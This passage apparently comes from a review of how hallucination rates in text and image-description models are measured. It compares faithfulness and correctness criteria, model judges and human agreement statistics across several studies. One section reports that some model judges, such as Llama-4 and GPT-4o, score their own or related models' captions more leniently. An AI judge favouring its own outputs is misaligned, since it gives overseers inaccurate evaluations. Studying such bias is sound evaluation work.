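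When researchers count claims, the faithfulness and correctness rates can differ greatly. In Song and colleagues' sample of VeriScore claims, 3% were contradicted and 42% were inconclusive. The faithfulness rate counts both as hallucinated, so it is 45%. The correctness rate counts only false claims, so it could be anywhere from about 3% to 45%, depending on how many of the inconclusive claims are false. Someone would have to research each of them to find out.

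### 900 answers under both criteria

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three public collections: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception). Three small open models each answered all 300, giving 900 answers. One annotator labeled every answer under the correctness criterion, checking Wikipedia or the web when the reference didn't settle a detail. A second annotator labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90%.

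Seven models then judged the same answers, each with three prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and it forbids the use of outside knowledge. The correctness prompt explains that a claim can be absent from the reference without contradicting it, and gives the judge a short series of questions to answer. The last prompt adds rules for special cases, such as a reference that reads "unknown". The table below leaves it out because its judgments were no more consistent with the annotator's than those from the plain correctness prompt.

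The paper reports each judge's bias, which is the judge's hallucination rate minus the annotator's. Adding the bias to the annotator's rate gives the judge's rate. For Mistral-7B, the annotator's rate was 51.0% and GPT-5.4's bias with the faithfulness prompt was 48.0 percentage points, so GPT-5.4 flagged 99.0% of the answers. The table shows the rates for three of the seven judges.

| Judge | Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
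|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | Correctness | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 48.3% | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Faithfulness | 67.0% | 57.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Correctness | 42.7% | 34.7% | 53.7% |

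With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator considered free of hallucinations, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28. With the correctness prompt, the two judges' rates were within seven points of each other for every answering model.

This doesn't make Claude Opus 4.7 the better judge of faithfulness, because the annotator applied the correctness criterion, and a judge that follows the faithfulness prompt exactly should often disagree with the annotator. Most of Mistral-7B's answers probably go beyond a reference of a few words, in which case 99% may be close to the true faithfulness rate. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have accepted many true additions despite the prompt. Nobody labeled the answers by hand under the faithfulness criterion, so the study doesn't show which judge applied it more accurately. It does show that two papers could use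 the same written definition and report 54% and 99% for the same text.

The three answering models rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them vary. GPT-5.4 scores Gemma-2-9B 1.7 points ahead of Llama-3-8B with the faithfulness prompt and 9.3 points ahead with the correctness prompt.

The choice of criterion can matter more for accurate models, because an answer with a real error counts as hallucinated under either criterion. The annotator found hallucinations in 72% of the HotpotQA answers but about 30% of the others. For Llama-3-8B's answers, switching GPT-5-mini to the correctness prompt raised its agreement with the annotator from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.82 on HotpotQA, and from 0.45 to 0.81 on TriviaQA. If a model makes very few errors, most of the hallucinations counted under the faithfulness criterion may be true statements that are missing from the reference.

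The correctness criterion is also harder to apply, because the judge has to determine whether an added detail is true. The paper mentions no search tool, so the judges presumably relied on memory. Llama-3-8B, judging with the correctness prompt, missed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinated answers and would have put the hallucination rate at 12.7%. It had passed a test of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so it could follow the rule but perhaps couldn't identify false details.

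### Labels from text comparison

Some researchers compare answers with references automatically instead of asking a judge. An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Valjakka and colleagues used the entailment model T5-11B and counted an answer as hallucinated if the probability that it followed from its reference was below 50%. This method flagged about 96% of all answers, including 468 of the 499 that the annotator considered free of hallucinations.

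The method can't distinguish a true addition from a false one, because it checks only whether a statement follows from the reference. Some of its false alarms may also occur because the model was given the reference without the question, as the paper's description suggests. It might then reject even a plain sentence with the right answer, since nothing about a river follows from the single word "Melbourne". Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 1% helped, but kappa was still no higher than 0.40 for any answering model.

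Word overlap is also a poor guide when the reference is short. Several studies of hallucination detectors accept an answer if its ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, is above 0.3 or 0.5. In this study, the cutoffs that best matched the annotator's judgments were between 0.03 and 0.07. A correct answer of fifty words can't have much overlap with a reference of one or two, so a cutoff of 0.5 rejects it for being long.

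### Two tests of the cause

To check that true additions cause the extra flags, Valjakka and colleagues removed the additions from the 140 answers that both annotators had labeled free of hallucinations. They had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the part that answered the question. It could only delete words, not change or reorder them. People then compared the short versions with the originals and rejected two, which left 138 pairs. The average answer fell from 48 words to 16.

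GPT-5-mini judged both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the short ones (23.2%). Without the addition, 45 answers were no longer flagged, including the one about the River Yarra, and four were newly flagged.

More than half of the false alarms therefore disappeared. The true share due to additions may be higher, because the people who checked the short versions were told to ignore any remaining additions. Other flags may be mistakes by GPT-5-mini.

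The correctness prompt is also much longer than the faithfulness prompt, so a judge might do better with it simply because its steps are more detailed. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a detailed faithfulness prompt and a short correctness prompt, and ran GPT-5-mini on all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. The short correctness prompt covers additions in one sentence: "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." The table shows the hallucination rates, calculated from the paper's error counts. The annotator's rate was 44.6%.

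| Criterion | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Correctness | 43.8% | 44.1% |

Switching between the correctness and faithfulness criteria changed the rate by about 29 points with short prompts and 34 with detailed ones. Adding detail to the prompt changed it by about 5 points under faithfulness and hardly at all under correctness. Agreement with the annotator also varied mainly with the criterion, with a kappa above 0.7 for both correctness prompts and 0.41 or less for both faithfulness prompts.

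These answers to questions are shorter than full descriptions. They were limited to 96 or 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 258 of the 900 broke off in the middle. Under the faithfulness criterion, nearly every full description would contain at least one unsupported claim, so the share of claims that are unsupported would be more useful than a yes-or-no label for each description.

### Three rules for one photograph

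For image descriptions, the judge can compare a statement with the photograph itself or with what annotators wrote about it, and instructions differ in how they treat statements missing from the reference. Under OPERA's rule, the judge flags anything the annotations don't mention, so unlabeled trees on a ski slope would count as hallucinated.

*ClaimDiff-RL* has a more lenient rule. Where the model's caption differs from a human one, the judge checks the image and labels the model's claim "verified", "false" or "ambiguous". Only "false" claims count as hallucinated. The paper describes these as claims that the image contradicts, but under the judge's prompt, an extra claim is "false" if its content is "NOT visible in the image". The image may not contradict a claim about something out of sight, so the judge has to decide whether to label such a claim "false" or "ambiguous".

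The judge that marks individual words in *SAVAA* is the most lenient of the three because it flags a word only when the image clearly contradicts it.

Suppose a model describes a photograph like this: "A woman in a red coat and a hat walks a brown dog on a leash along a beach. Gulls fly under a gray sky. A ship passes in the distance, and a child hides behind the rocks." The description makes ten claims. In the photograph, the coat is blue. The gulls and the gray sky are clearly visible, but no annotator mentioned them. The ship is a blurred shape that could be something else. There are rocks, but no sign of a child.

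| Claims | In the annotations? | Flag if not annotated | Flag if not visible, unless ambiguous | Flag if clearly contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman walking a dog, hat, brown dog, leash, beach | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red coat | No, they mention a blue coat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gulls, gray sky | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Child behind the rocks | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | | 5/10 = 50% | 2/10 = 20% | 1/10 = 10% |

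The first rule follows OPERA, the second *ClaimDiff-RL* and the third *SAVAA*. If the judge using the second rule called the claim ambiguous because the rocks could hide a child, that rule would also give a rate of 10%.

The model almost certainly made up the child, yet the most lenient rule doesn't count the claim as hallucinated because a photograph can't show what is behind a rock. The correctness criterion of Valjakka and colleagues would flag the claim if it were false, but there is usually no way to check who was behind the rock. So in practice, a rule for photographs that requires evidence against a claim is more lenient than the correctness criterion for text.

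With CHAIR's fixed list of objects, the two criteria give nearly the same result, because a missing label is good evidence that the object isn't there.

Published figures rarely show the effect of the rule alone. *SAVAA* used GPT-5-mini to detect hallucinations in Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions, and reports that 24.7% of the words were hallucinated in one test and 5.6% of the tokens in another. But the tests used different photographs, and the first probably counted every word of a rejected sentence.

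A rule that flags unsupported claims can produce fewer flags than one that flags contradicted claims, even though it sounds stricter. *ClaimDiff-RL* also tested a version of its judge without the human caption. This version splits the model's caption into claims and flags any that the image doesn't support, unless the evidence is unclear. It found 0.97 hallucinated claims per caption, compared with 1.52 for the judge with the human caption. It flagged at least one claim in 48% of captions, compared with 69%. According to the paper, this is because the human caption helps the judge detect details it would otherwise miss.

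Hedged statements also need a rule. The judge that *ClaimDiff-RL* uses to train its captioning model counts "the coat might be red or blue" as an error if the coat is clearly blue, but accepts it if the light makes the color hard to see. Mickus and colleagues' annotators let hedged wording pass, so a model that hedges a lot would look more accurate in their study.

### "Uncertain" and "partly supported"

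Many judges can choose labels between supported and unsupported, and researchers have to decide how much each one adds to the rate. With U unsupported units, P partly supported units, Q uncertain units and N units in total, the rate is

hallucination rate = (U + w_P × P + w_Q × Q) / N

The weights w_P and w_Q range from 0, where the unit counts as correct, to 1, where it counts as fully hallucinated.

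Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026), in *Trust Before Fusion*, tested how well question-answering systems cope when some of the texts and images they retrieve contain planted errors. A judge scored each complete answer against clean evidence: 1 if supported, 0.5 if partly supported, 0.25 if uncertain and 0 if unsupported. Subtracting the average score from 1 gives a hallucination rate with w_P = 0.5 and w_Q = 0.75, so an uncertain answer counts as three quarters of a hallucination. In a separate check of individual claims, uncertain claims scored 0, so w_Q = 1.

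Suppose a judge labels 6 of 10 answers supported, 1 partly supported, 2 uncertain and 1 unsupported. If the partly supported answer always counts as half a hallucination, the hallucination rate depends on how we count the two uncertain answers, as follows.

| Treatment of uncertain answers | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | (1 + 0.5) / 10 | 15% |
| Leave out of the calculation | (1 + 0.5) / 8 | 19% |
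| Count as three quarters of a hallucination | (1 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 10 | 30% |
| Count as hallucinated | (1 + 0.5 + 2) / 10 | 35% |

SHR and *ClaimDiff-RL* use the first treatment, and VeriScore uses the last one. Two studies whose judges gave identical labels may therefore report percentages 20 points apart, and readers can't tell why if the papers give only the final percentage.

An average also doesn't show how errors are spread across answers. In the main test by Eletter and colleagues, a system that used both text and images scored 0.908 with clean text and 0.490 with corrupted text. The lower score could mean that about half the answers were entirely wrong, or that nearly all of them were partly right. In the first case, it would be dangerous to rely on the system without checking, while in the second, almost every answer would need corrections.

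Splitting answers into claims removes much of the need for a "partly supported" label, since the caption about the dog on the sofa becomes four supported claims and one false one. Splitting doesn't help with uncertainty, because a blurred shape in the distance is just as hard to identify.

### Which criterion fits which task

The faithfulness criterion suits summaries and answers drawn from supplied documents. For example, a summary of a hospital stay might correctly state the usual dose of a drug when that dose appears nowhere in the patient's record. A doctor could easily mistake it for the dose the patient received. The correctness criterion would not classify the statement as hallucinated, even though its absence from the record is what makes it harmful.

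The faithfulness criterion is also easier to apply, because the judge needs only the reference and doesn't have to know anything about the subject.

The correctness criterion makes more sense for open questions. The reference answer "Melbourne" is meant to identify the right city, not list everything true about it, so a model shouldn't lose marks for adding that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. Training a model on faithfulness labels for such questions could teach it to answer in a single word. However, the correctness rate depends on the judge's knowledge and the information it can find, and a judge with little knowledge will miss errors and make a model look accurate.

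Image descriptions fall somewhere in between. A blind person who relies on a description can't check whether there is a child behind the rocks, so an invention that the photograph doesn't contradict is still a serious error. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to mark any factual claim the image can't verify, and that rule seems better suited to this use. It would flag the coat, the ship and the child, for a rate of 30%, and wouldn't penalize the model for mentioning gulls that the annotators left out.

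Valjakka and colleagues recommend that researchers name their criterion, include it in the judge's prompt, and test the judge against human labels made under the same criterion. Two annotators who both apply the faithfulness criterion can agree on every answer, but their labels would still be the wrong standard for testing correctness. Researchers could also publish separate counts of supported, contradicted and undecided claims, so that readers could calculate the faithfulness rate and see how much the correctness rate could differ from it.

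## How far human judges agree

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its labels with people's labels, but people also disagree with each other about hallucinations. The two researchers who audited VeriScore agreed on only 78% of the claims. Agreement depends heavily on what the annotators label and what they can check it against.

### Marking segments of an image description

M-HalDetect was one of the first large sets of human labels for long image descriptions. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had ten people label 16,000 descriptions by InstructBLIP, four for each of 4,000 photographs. To qualify, annotators had to score at least 85% on example tasks in a training course. They then gave each segment of a description one of four labels:

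- accurate, if the objects are in the image and the text describes them correctly
- inaccurate, if an object is missing or misdescribed, or if an interpretation is implausible
- analysis, for subjective remarks that the image can't confirm
- unsure, as a last resort

Suppose the caption reads "A brown dog sleeps on a red sofa, giving the room a cozy feel", but the sofa in the image is blue. An annotator could mark the dog as accurate, "red sofa" as inaccurate and the remark about the room as analysis.

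Annotators could skip a few words in a sentence with many segments, and unmarked words counted as accurate, so an overlooked error lowered the measured hallucination rate. But when Gunjal and colleagues converted the segments into sentence labels to train a hallucination detector, they treated a sentence as inaccurate if any segment was inaccurate or unsure. If 20 of 100 sentences had an inaccurate segment and another 5 had an unsure segment but no inaccurate one, this rule would raise the sentence-level rate from 20% to 25%.

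### Checking claims against news articles

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a method for tracing hallucinations in systems that write an answer in several steps. For one of the paper's test sets, such a system answered 20 questions about a collection of 1,479 news articles, and a language model extracted 560 claims from the answers.

Six freelancers took a screening test of 42 claims, and the researchers hired four of them. The four got detailed feedback after the test and again after the first batch of claims. They judged each claim using only nine or ten articles, not their own knowledge. For example, a claim that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States lacked support if the articles didn't mention it. One of the researchers labeled the same claims with access to all the articles.

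| Annotator's label | How the researchers counted it |
|---|---|
| All parts are supported | Fully supported |
| At least one part is refuted | Not fully supported |
| Insufficient evidence | Not fully supported |
| Conflicting evidence with no clear resolution | Inconclusive |
| I don't understand the claim | Left out |

Annotators had to paste in a quotation as evidence whenever they chose the label "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting". They could also mark any label as uncertain, and were told in the instructions that this would not count against them.

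Metropolitansky and Larson measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha was 0.49 across the five annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, as with kappa. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where nobody reported uncertainty, and 0.38 for the rest. Annotators therefore had some sense of which claims were hard, and recording their uncertainty in a dataset helps users find those claims.

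### One set of labels, three hallucination rates

When annotators disagree, researchers need a rule for combining their labels. Suppose three people check 100 claims (the numbers are invented).

| Annotators who flag the claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| All three | 6 |
| Two | 6 |
| One | 18 |
| None | 70 |

The same labels from three annotators give a hallucination rate of 30% if one flag is enough, 12% by majority vote, and 6% if all three must agree.

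The best rule for combining three annotators' labels depends on the mistakes they make. If each one independently catches 80% of the hallucinated claims, at least one of them will catch 99%, a majority 90%, and all three together only 51%. But if each one also wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims, counting every claim that any annotator flags will wrongly include 14% of the correct ones, while majority vote will include under 1%. Majority vote is therefore a sensible default, though it can't correct a mistake that most annotators share.

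The level of agreement also depends on how it is measured. On average, any two of these annotators agree on 84% of the claims and disagree on 16%. The share of claims they flag also averages 16%, so two labels drawn at random would differ about 27% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.27, or about 0.41. A "free-marginal" version of alpha assumes that chance would produce each label equally often. Two random labels would then differ half the time, and alpha would be 1 − 0.16/0.50, or 0.68.

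### Agreement on presence, type and span

Mickus and colleagues used the free-marginal version to measure how well annotators agreed on whether an answer about an image contained a hallucination. Three people labeled each answer, after practicing on sample items and attending a briefing. Under the guidelines, they were to mark only the characters that would have to change to make the answer correct, and to label each marked span as an invention, a mischaracterization, misread text, a miscount or "other".

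The answers included random model outputs, outputs that a model judge had picked to get a better balance of hallucination types, and answers that people had written with a deliberate mistake. The table shows how often annotators agreed on whether there was a hallucination and, where all of them saw one, on its type. The percentages are derived from the free-marginal alphas. The alphas for type use the standard formula, so they aren't comparable with those for presence.

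| Answers | Alpha for presence | Pairs of annotators that agree on presence | Alpha for type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model outputs | 0.41 | 71% | 0.43 |
| Outputs picked by a model judge | 0.46 | 73% | 0.50 |
| Written by people | 0.57 | 79% | 0.63 |

The human-written answers were probably easier to judge because the writers were told to include only one type of mistake and to make it discoverable from the image. Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the answer. For presence, Mickus and colleagues report an alpha of 0.50 for Gemma3's answers but only 0.30 for QwenVL's, which means that pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of Gemma3's answers and 65% of QwenVL's. In a comparison of the two models, the labels for QwenVL would therefore be less reliable.

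To compare marked spans, researchers usually calculate intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = characters that both annotators marked / characters that either annotator marked

If one person marks "red" and another marks "red sofa", the IoU is 3/8, or 0.38, even though both found the same error. In the answers the model judge picked, average IoU was 0.42, or 0.31 if the annotators also had to choose the same type.

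All three annotators found hallucinated text in the French answer about the black sheep, but they disagreed about how much of it was hallucinated. All 168 characters of the answer were marked by at least one annotator, 127 by at least two, and 74 by all three. The share of hallucinated text is therefore 100%, 76% or 44%, depending on whether a character must be marked by one, two or three annotators to count.

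Answers without hallucinations can inflate average span agreement. *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), which describes a system for detecting hallucinated spans, assigns an IoU of 1 when both markings are empty. If two annotators mark nothing in the same five of ten answers and average an IoU of 0.3 on the other five, their overall average is 0.65.

### Re-labeling a competition's answers

REFIND was an entry in Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition to find hallucinated spans in model answers in 14 languages. The organizers scored IoU against the text that more than half of their annotators had marked. A second set of labels included anything that at least one annotator had marked.

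Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, labeled the English validation set themselves to understand the task better. Their average IoU with the official labels was 0.43, and individual annotators ranged from 0.37 to 0.48. They suggest the low agreement was partly because they didn't have the exact reference texts, and that the official guidelines may have differed from theirs.

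Their best system had an IoU of 0.57 on the same answers, and they conclude that a model can detect hallucinations with "better-than-human accuracy". But the comparison shows only that the system's spans were closer to the official ones. The team had optimized the system's prompt against official labels, so it could pick up conventions, such as whether to mark "red" or "red sofa", that a person working without those labels has no way to learn.

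*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) also reports that models can match the agreement among crowdworkers who passed a qualification test, although agreement between models and people was only moderate overall. If those crowdworkers agree little with each other, a model can match their level of agreement and still mark different words from any particular person.

### Why agreement is higher in some studies

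Annotators probably agree more when they have a clear answer to compare with. The two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues agreed on 90% of the answers they both labeled, while pairs of annotators in the study by Mickus and colleagues agreed on 71% to 79%. Valjakka and colleagues had a short reference answer for each question, and their annotators only had to decide whether each answer was hallucinated, not mark every unsupported detail.

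Planted errors also make the task easier because annotators can see what changed instead of searching a long text for errors. In *HalluVerse25* (2025), two native speakers of each language received 45 minutes of training, then saw an original sentence next to an edited version. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) uses the same side-by-side method for answers to questions and summaries of dialogues.

| Study | What annotators judged | Measure | Agreement |
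|---|---|---|---|
| *Halluverse-M^3* | Edited text next to the original | Cohen's kappa | 0.83 on average |
| *HalluVerse25* | Edited sentence next to the original | Cohen's kappa | 0.72 to 0.81 |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Claims against nine or ten articles | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 |
| Mickus and colleagues | Whole answers against an image | Free-marginal alpha | 0.41 to 0.57 |
| Mickus and colleagues | Exact spans, for answers picked by a model judge | IoU | 0.42 |
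| Huang and colleagues | Exact spans, compared with official labels | IoU | 0.43 |

The size of the unit doesn't explain these differences, since people agreed far more about whole edited texts than about whole answers to questions about an image. The IoU figures also aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared directly with the others.

High agreement is evidence that the labels are reliable for the task the annotators were given. It isn't evidence that labels would be reliable for a 200-word description with no reference text, where annotators have to find the errors themselves and decide how much support each statement needs.

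### Mistakes and reasonable differences

After reviewing the disputed claims, Metropolitansky and Larson concluded that some disagreements came from annotators' errors and others from reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence. They kept the majority label for 81% of the claims. For the rest, they used the label from the author who had served as the fifth annotator, because the claim needed articles that the freelancers hadn't seen, there was no majority, or the freelancers had misapplied the instructions or missed evidence.

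About 13% of the claims needed the extra articles. If the author decided all of those, the other two reasons account for only about 6% of the claims (about 34). So the freelancers' majority was rarely wrong by the author's standards, even though alpha was only 0.49. But the author decided the hardest cases, and another researcher might have decided some of them differently.

The annotation instructions give "India is larger than China" as an example of a claim with two reasonable readings, since it is true of population but false of land area. The instructions also count a claim as supported if the articles "strongly imply" it, and careful readers can disagree about whether an implication is strong enough.

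Some disagreements may come from the guidelines. According to the main text of Mickus and colleagues' paper, expressions of uncertainty are not hallucinations. The guidelines are stricter, requiring annotators to leave a phrase such as "it looks like" unmarked but still judge the claim that goes with it. For "It looks like the man is a teacher", one annotator might mark "teacher" and another might mark nothing.

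People can also disagree without being careless. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition on detecting hallucinations in short outputs such as translations and definitions, five annotators judged each output on whether it followed from a reference. The organizers reviewed 200 labels, half of them from the five fastest annotators, who had each labeled 20 items in under three and a half minutes. They could reconstruct a line of reasoning for every label, but found that annotators often disagreed about what was a hallucination. This is a lenient test, since a wrong label can have an understandable reason behind it, but it suggests that better screening wouldn't remove all the disagreement.

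Discussion can produce a single label without removing the ambiguity. The annotators for *HalluVerse25* discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, so its kappa describes their labels before the discussion. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found that seeing a model's reasons and marked spans can change the decisions of people who settle disputes between annotators, especially in datasets with coarse labels. An explanation may help them notice an error the first annotators missed, but it may also lead them to accept a wrong label.

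### What "human-verified" guarantees

"Human-verified" means people checked some or all of the labels. It doesn't guarantee that they agreed, could settle every case, or caught most errors.

Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, had seven volunteers check claims from image captions. The volunteers first judged whether the caption made the claim, with the image hidden, and then whether the image supported the claim, with the caption hidden. They didn't know which set of captions a claim came from or what the model judges had decided. They made 217 judgments of image support on 137 claims, of which 72% were "yes", 4% were "no" and 21% were "uncertain". The hallucination rate is 4% if only "no" counts as hallucinated, and 25% if "uncertain" counts too.

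Oh and colleagues compared two model judges with the volunteers on only the 43 claims with a settled human label. The judges agreed with people on about 84% and 85% of these, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. These figures provide little evidence of how the judges handle the claims that people found difficult.

A check against earlier human labels can also test for only one kind of error. Metropolitansky and Larson found 79 claims that followed from statements people had already approved in an older version of their dataset. Their annotators labeled 78 of these as fully supported. This suggests that the annotators rarely rejected supported claims, but it doesn't measure how often they accepted unsupported ones, because all 79 claims should have had support.

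## What model judges miss and how much they differ

Having people check long texts is slow and expensive, so many published hallucination rates come from a model judge. Two model judges can produce very different rates for the same text, partly because not all judges get the same evidence.

### What the judge can see

Suppose again that a caption reads "A brown dog sleeps on a red sofa" and the sofa in the image is blue.

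| What the judge gets with the caption | Can it catch the red sofa? | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Yes, if it sees the color correctly | Misses small details, directions and counts |
| Human annotations of the image | Only if an annotator noted the color | Flags real things that nobody annotated |
| Nothing else | No | Misses any error that sounds plausible |

A judge given only the text can still detect contradictions between sentences and false statements about the world, but this rarely helps with image descriptions because hallucinations usually sound normal. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability Llama-4 assigned to sentences from image captions when given a random, unrelated image. On average, it assigned a higher probability to the incorrect sentences than to the correct ones.

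Text-only judges work much better when someone has established the facts in advance. In *HALP*, GPT-4 doesn't see the image but has the right answer to each question, so it only has to compare two texts. The judge in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* relies on images that were made to lack whatever the prompt asks about. This works only if the images turn out as planned. A later automated check, with deliberately strict criteria, confirmed 717 of the 800 images. For some of the other 83, a definite answer may not be a hallucination.

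For text-only answers, a web search can take the place of the image, as it does for OpenAI's judge.

### HalDec-Bench: 104,000 labeled sentences

A model judge can be unreliable even when it sees the image. Saito and colleagues tested 21 models as judges on about 104,000 sentences with human labels. Ten describing models wrote 93,180 of the sentences as captions for photographs and other web images. The other 11,157 come from scene descriptions that a language model wrote and an image generator then drew.

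Annotators labeled each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown, and the researchers left out the unknown ones. The researchers themselves reviewed any sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators called incorrect. They later rechecked 539 sentences and found that 97% of the labels were right.

The judge sees the image and one sentence at a time, and scores the sentence from 0 (wrong) to 100 (correct). Saito and colleagues summarize these scores with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 100% for a perfect judge and 50% for one that guesses.

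Suppose a judge gives two correct sentences scores of 90 and 70, and two incorrect sentences scores of 80 and 20. There are four ways to pair a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The correct sentence scores higher in every pair except 70 against 80, so the AUROC is three out of four, or 75%.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee an accurate hallucination rate, because the rate also depends on the cutoff score below which a sentence counts as hallucinated. If a judge gives every correct sentence 95 and every incorrect one 85, its AUROC is perfect, but with a cutoff of 50 the measured hallucination rate would be 0%.

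We can convert AUROC into the share of errors a judge catches if we assume that the scores of correct and incorrect sentences follow two bell curves of equal width. A judge with an AUROC of 80% would then catch about 46% of incorrect sentences at a cutoff where it wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. A judge with an AUROC of 54% would catch about 13% at the same false-flag rate, so it would flag incorrect sentences hardly more often than correct ones.

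The table shows the human-measured error rate for eight of the describing models, and the AUROC of four judges on their captions.

| Describing model | Incorrect sentences | Gemini-3-Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Llama-4 (400B) as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 85.2 | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 86.2 | 86.0 | 80.9 | 72.6 |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 14.8% | 83.0 | 78.4 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
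| Qwen-2 | 11.2% | 86.2 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| CogVLM | 8.5% | 87.4 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 80.7 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 58.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.6% | 54.2 | 60.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 75.8 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 55.9 |
| Average AUROC | | 79.8 | 77.9 | 72.1 | 65.9 |

Errors are hardest to detect in descriptions from the three strongest models, shown in the lower rows. Saito and colleagues explain that these models understand most scenes, so their remaining mistakes are subtle. A judge that works well on an older model may therefore miss most of a newer model's errors and make that model look better than it is.

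CogVLM made errors in about as few sentences as GPT-4o, but every judge in the table detected CogVLM's errors more easily, so a low error rate alone doesn't make errors hard to find. CogVLM wrote 3.7 sentences per image, compared with 6.4 for GPT-4o, so it may have avoided errors partly by writing less.

Older tests also overstate how well judges do on current captions. GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 94.6% on FOIL, a dataset in which a rule inserts the errors, and 85.4% on Gunjal and colleagues' labels for InstructBLIP. Its AUROC on GPT-4o's captions was only 69.7%.

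A weak judge can still help clean data. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama-4 (109B) scored highest, the share of incorrect sentences fell from 8.2% to 5.0%. Measuring a hallucination rate, however, requires judging every sentence, including the doubtful ones that could be discarded when choosing training captions.

### Do judges favor their own captions?

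Gemini-3-Pro is the best judge on average, but its AUROC on its own captions is only 54.2%. These captions are also hard for the other judges. The 21 judges averaged 54.9% on them, and the best, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, reached 62.2%. Saito and colleagues count Gemini-3-Pro's score as evidence that judges struggle to detect their own hallucinations, but a preference for its own writing can't explain the other 20 judges' low scores.

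Mistakes in the human labels may explain some of the difficulty. Only about 190 of Gemini-3-Pro's 2,483 sentences are labeled incorrect. If 3% of all the labels are wrong and every mistake is a correct sentence labeled incorrect, about 75 of those 190 sentences are correct. Even in this extreme case, a perfect judge would have an AUROC of about 80%, so most of the difficulty must have another cause.

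The evidence for self-preference is stronger for two other models:

- **Llama-4 (109B)** is within four points of GPT-5-mini on the captions of every other describing model. On its own captions, it is 13 points behind.
- **GPT-4o** is about seven points behind Gemini-2.0-flash on captions by GPT-4o and GPT-5, and never more than about two points behind on the rest. It may therefore favor captions from its own developer's models in general.

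GPT-5 shows little sign of self-preference, since it was the second-best of the 21 judges on its own captions. Self-preference is therefore worth checking for each judge separately. Researchers can compare the judge with another that performs similarly on other models' text.

### Opening sentences, directions and counts

GPT-4o and Llama-4 gave higher scores to sentences near the start of a caption, whether or not they were correct. The judges received each sentence alone, with no information about its position. Saito and colleagues suggest that opening sentences tend to be general overviews, and that models give higher scores to this familiar kind of text.

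The bias is partly justified, because the first sentence contains the fewest errors and the second to fourth contain the most. But the judges were also too lenient on incorrect first sentences, so they would tend to miss mistakes about the picture's main subject, and those may matter most to a reader.

Saito and colleagues also sorted the errors by type and compared the judges' scores. Judges were worst at noticing wrong directions, such as which way a bird is facing, and wrong counts, such as the number of people in the background. Errors in attributes like color were the most common kind for many describing models. If two models make the same number of errors, but one mostly gets directions wrong and the other mostly gets colors wrong, a model judge will probably rate the first as more accurate.

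Judges are even less reliable at finding where in a sentence the error is. In one test, four models were told that a sentence contained a hallucination and asked to mark it. Even for the best model, only 24% of the marked passages overlapped enough with the human marking to count as a match. This is consistent with the low word-level scores in DetailVerifyBench.

Giving the judge the preceding sentences of the caption as well didn't help much. GPT-5-mini's AUROC changed by −1.6 to +1.1 points, depending on the describing model, and Llama-4 sometimes stopped following the instructions.

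### Combining judges

Averaging the scores of two judges often gives better results than either judge alone, because they make somewhat different mistakes. The table shows Saito and colleagues' results from combining Llama-4 (109B) with GPT-5-mini.

| Describing model | AUROC of the combined judges | Change from the better single judge |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 86.0 | +4.5 |
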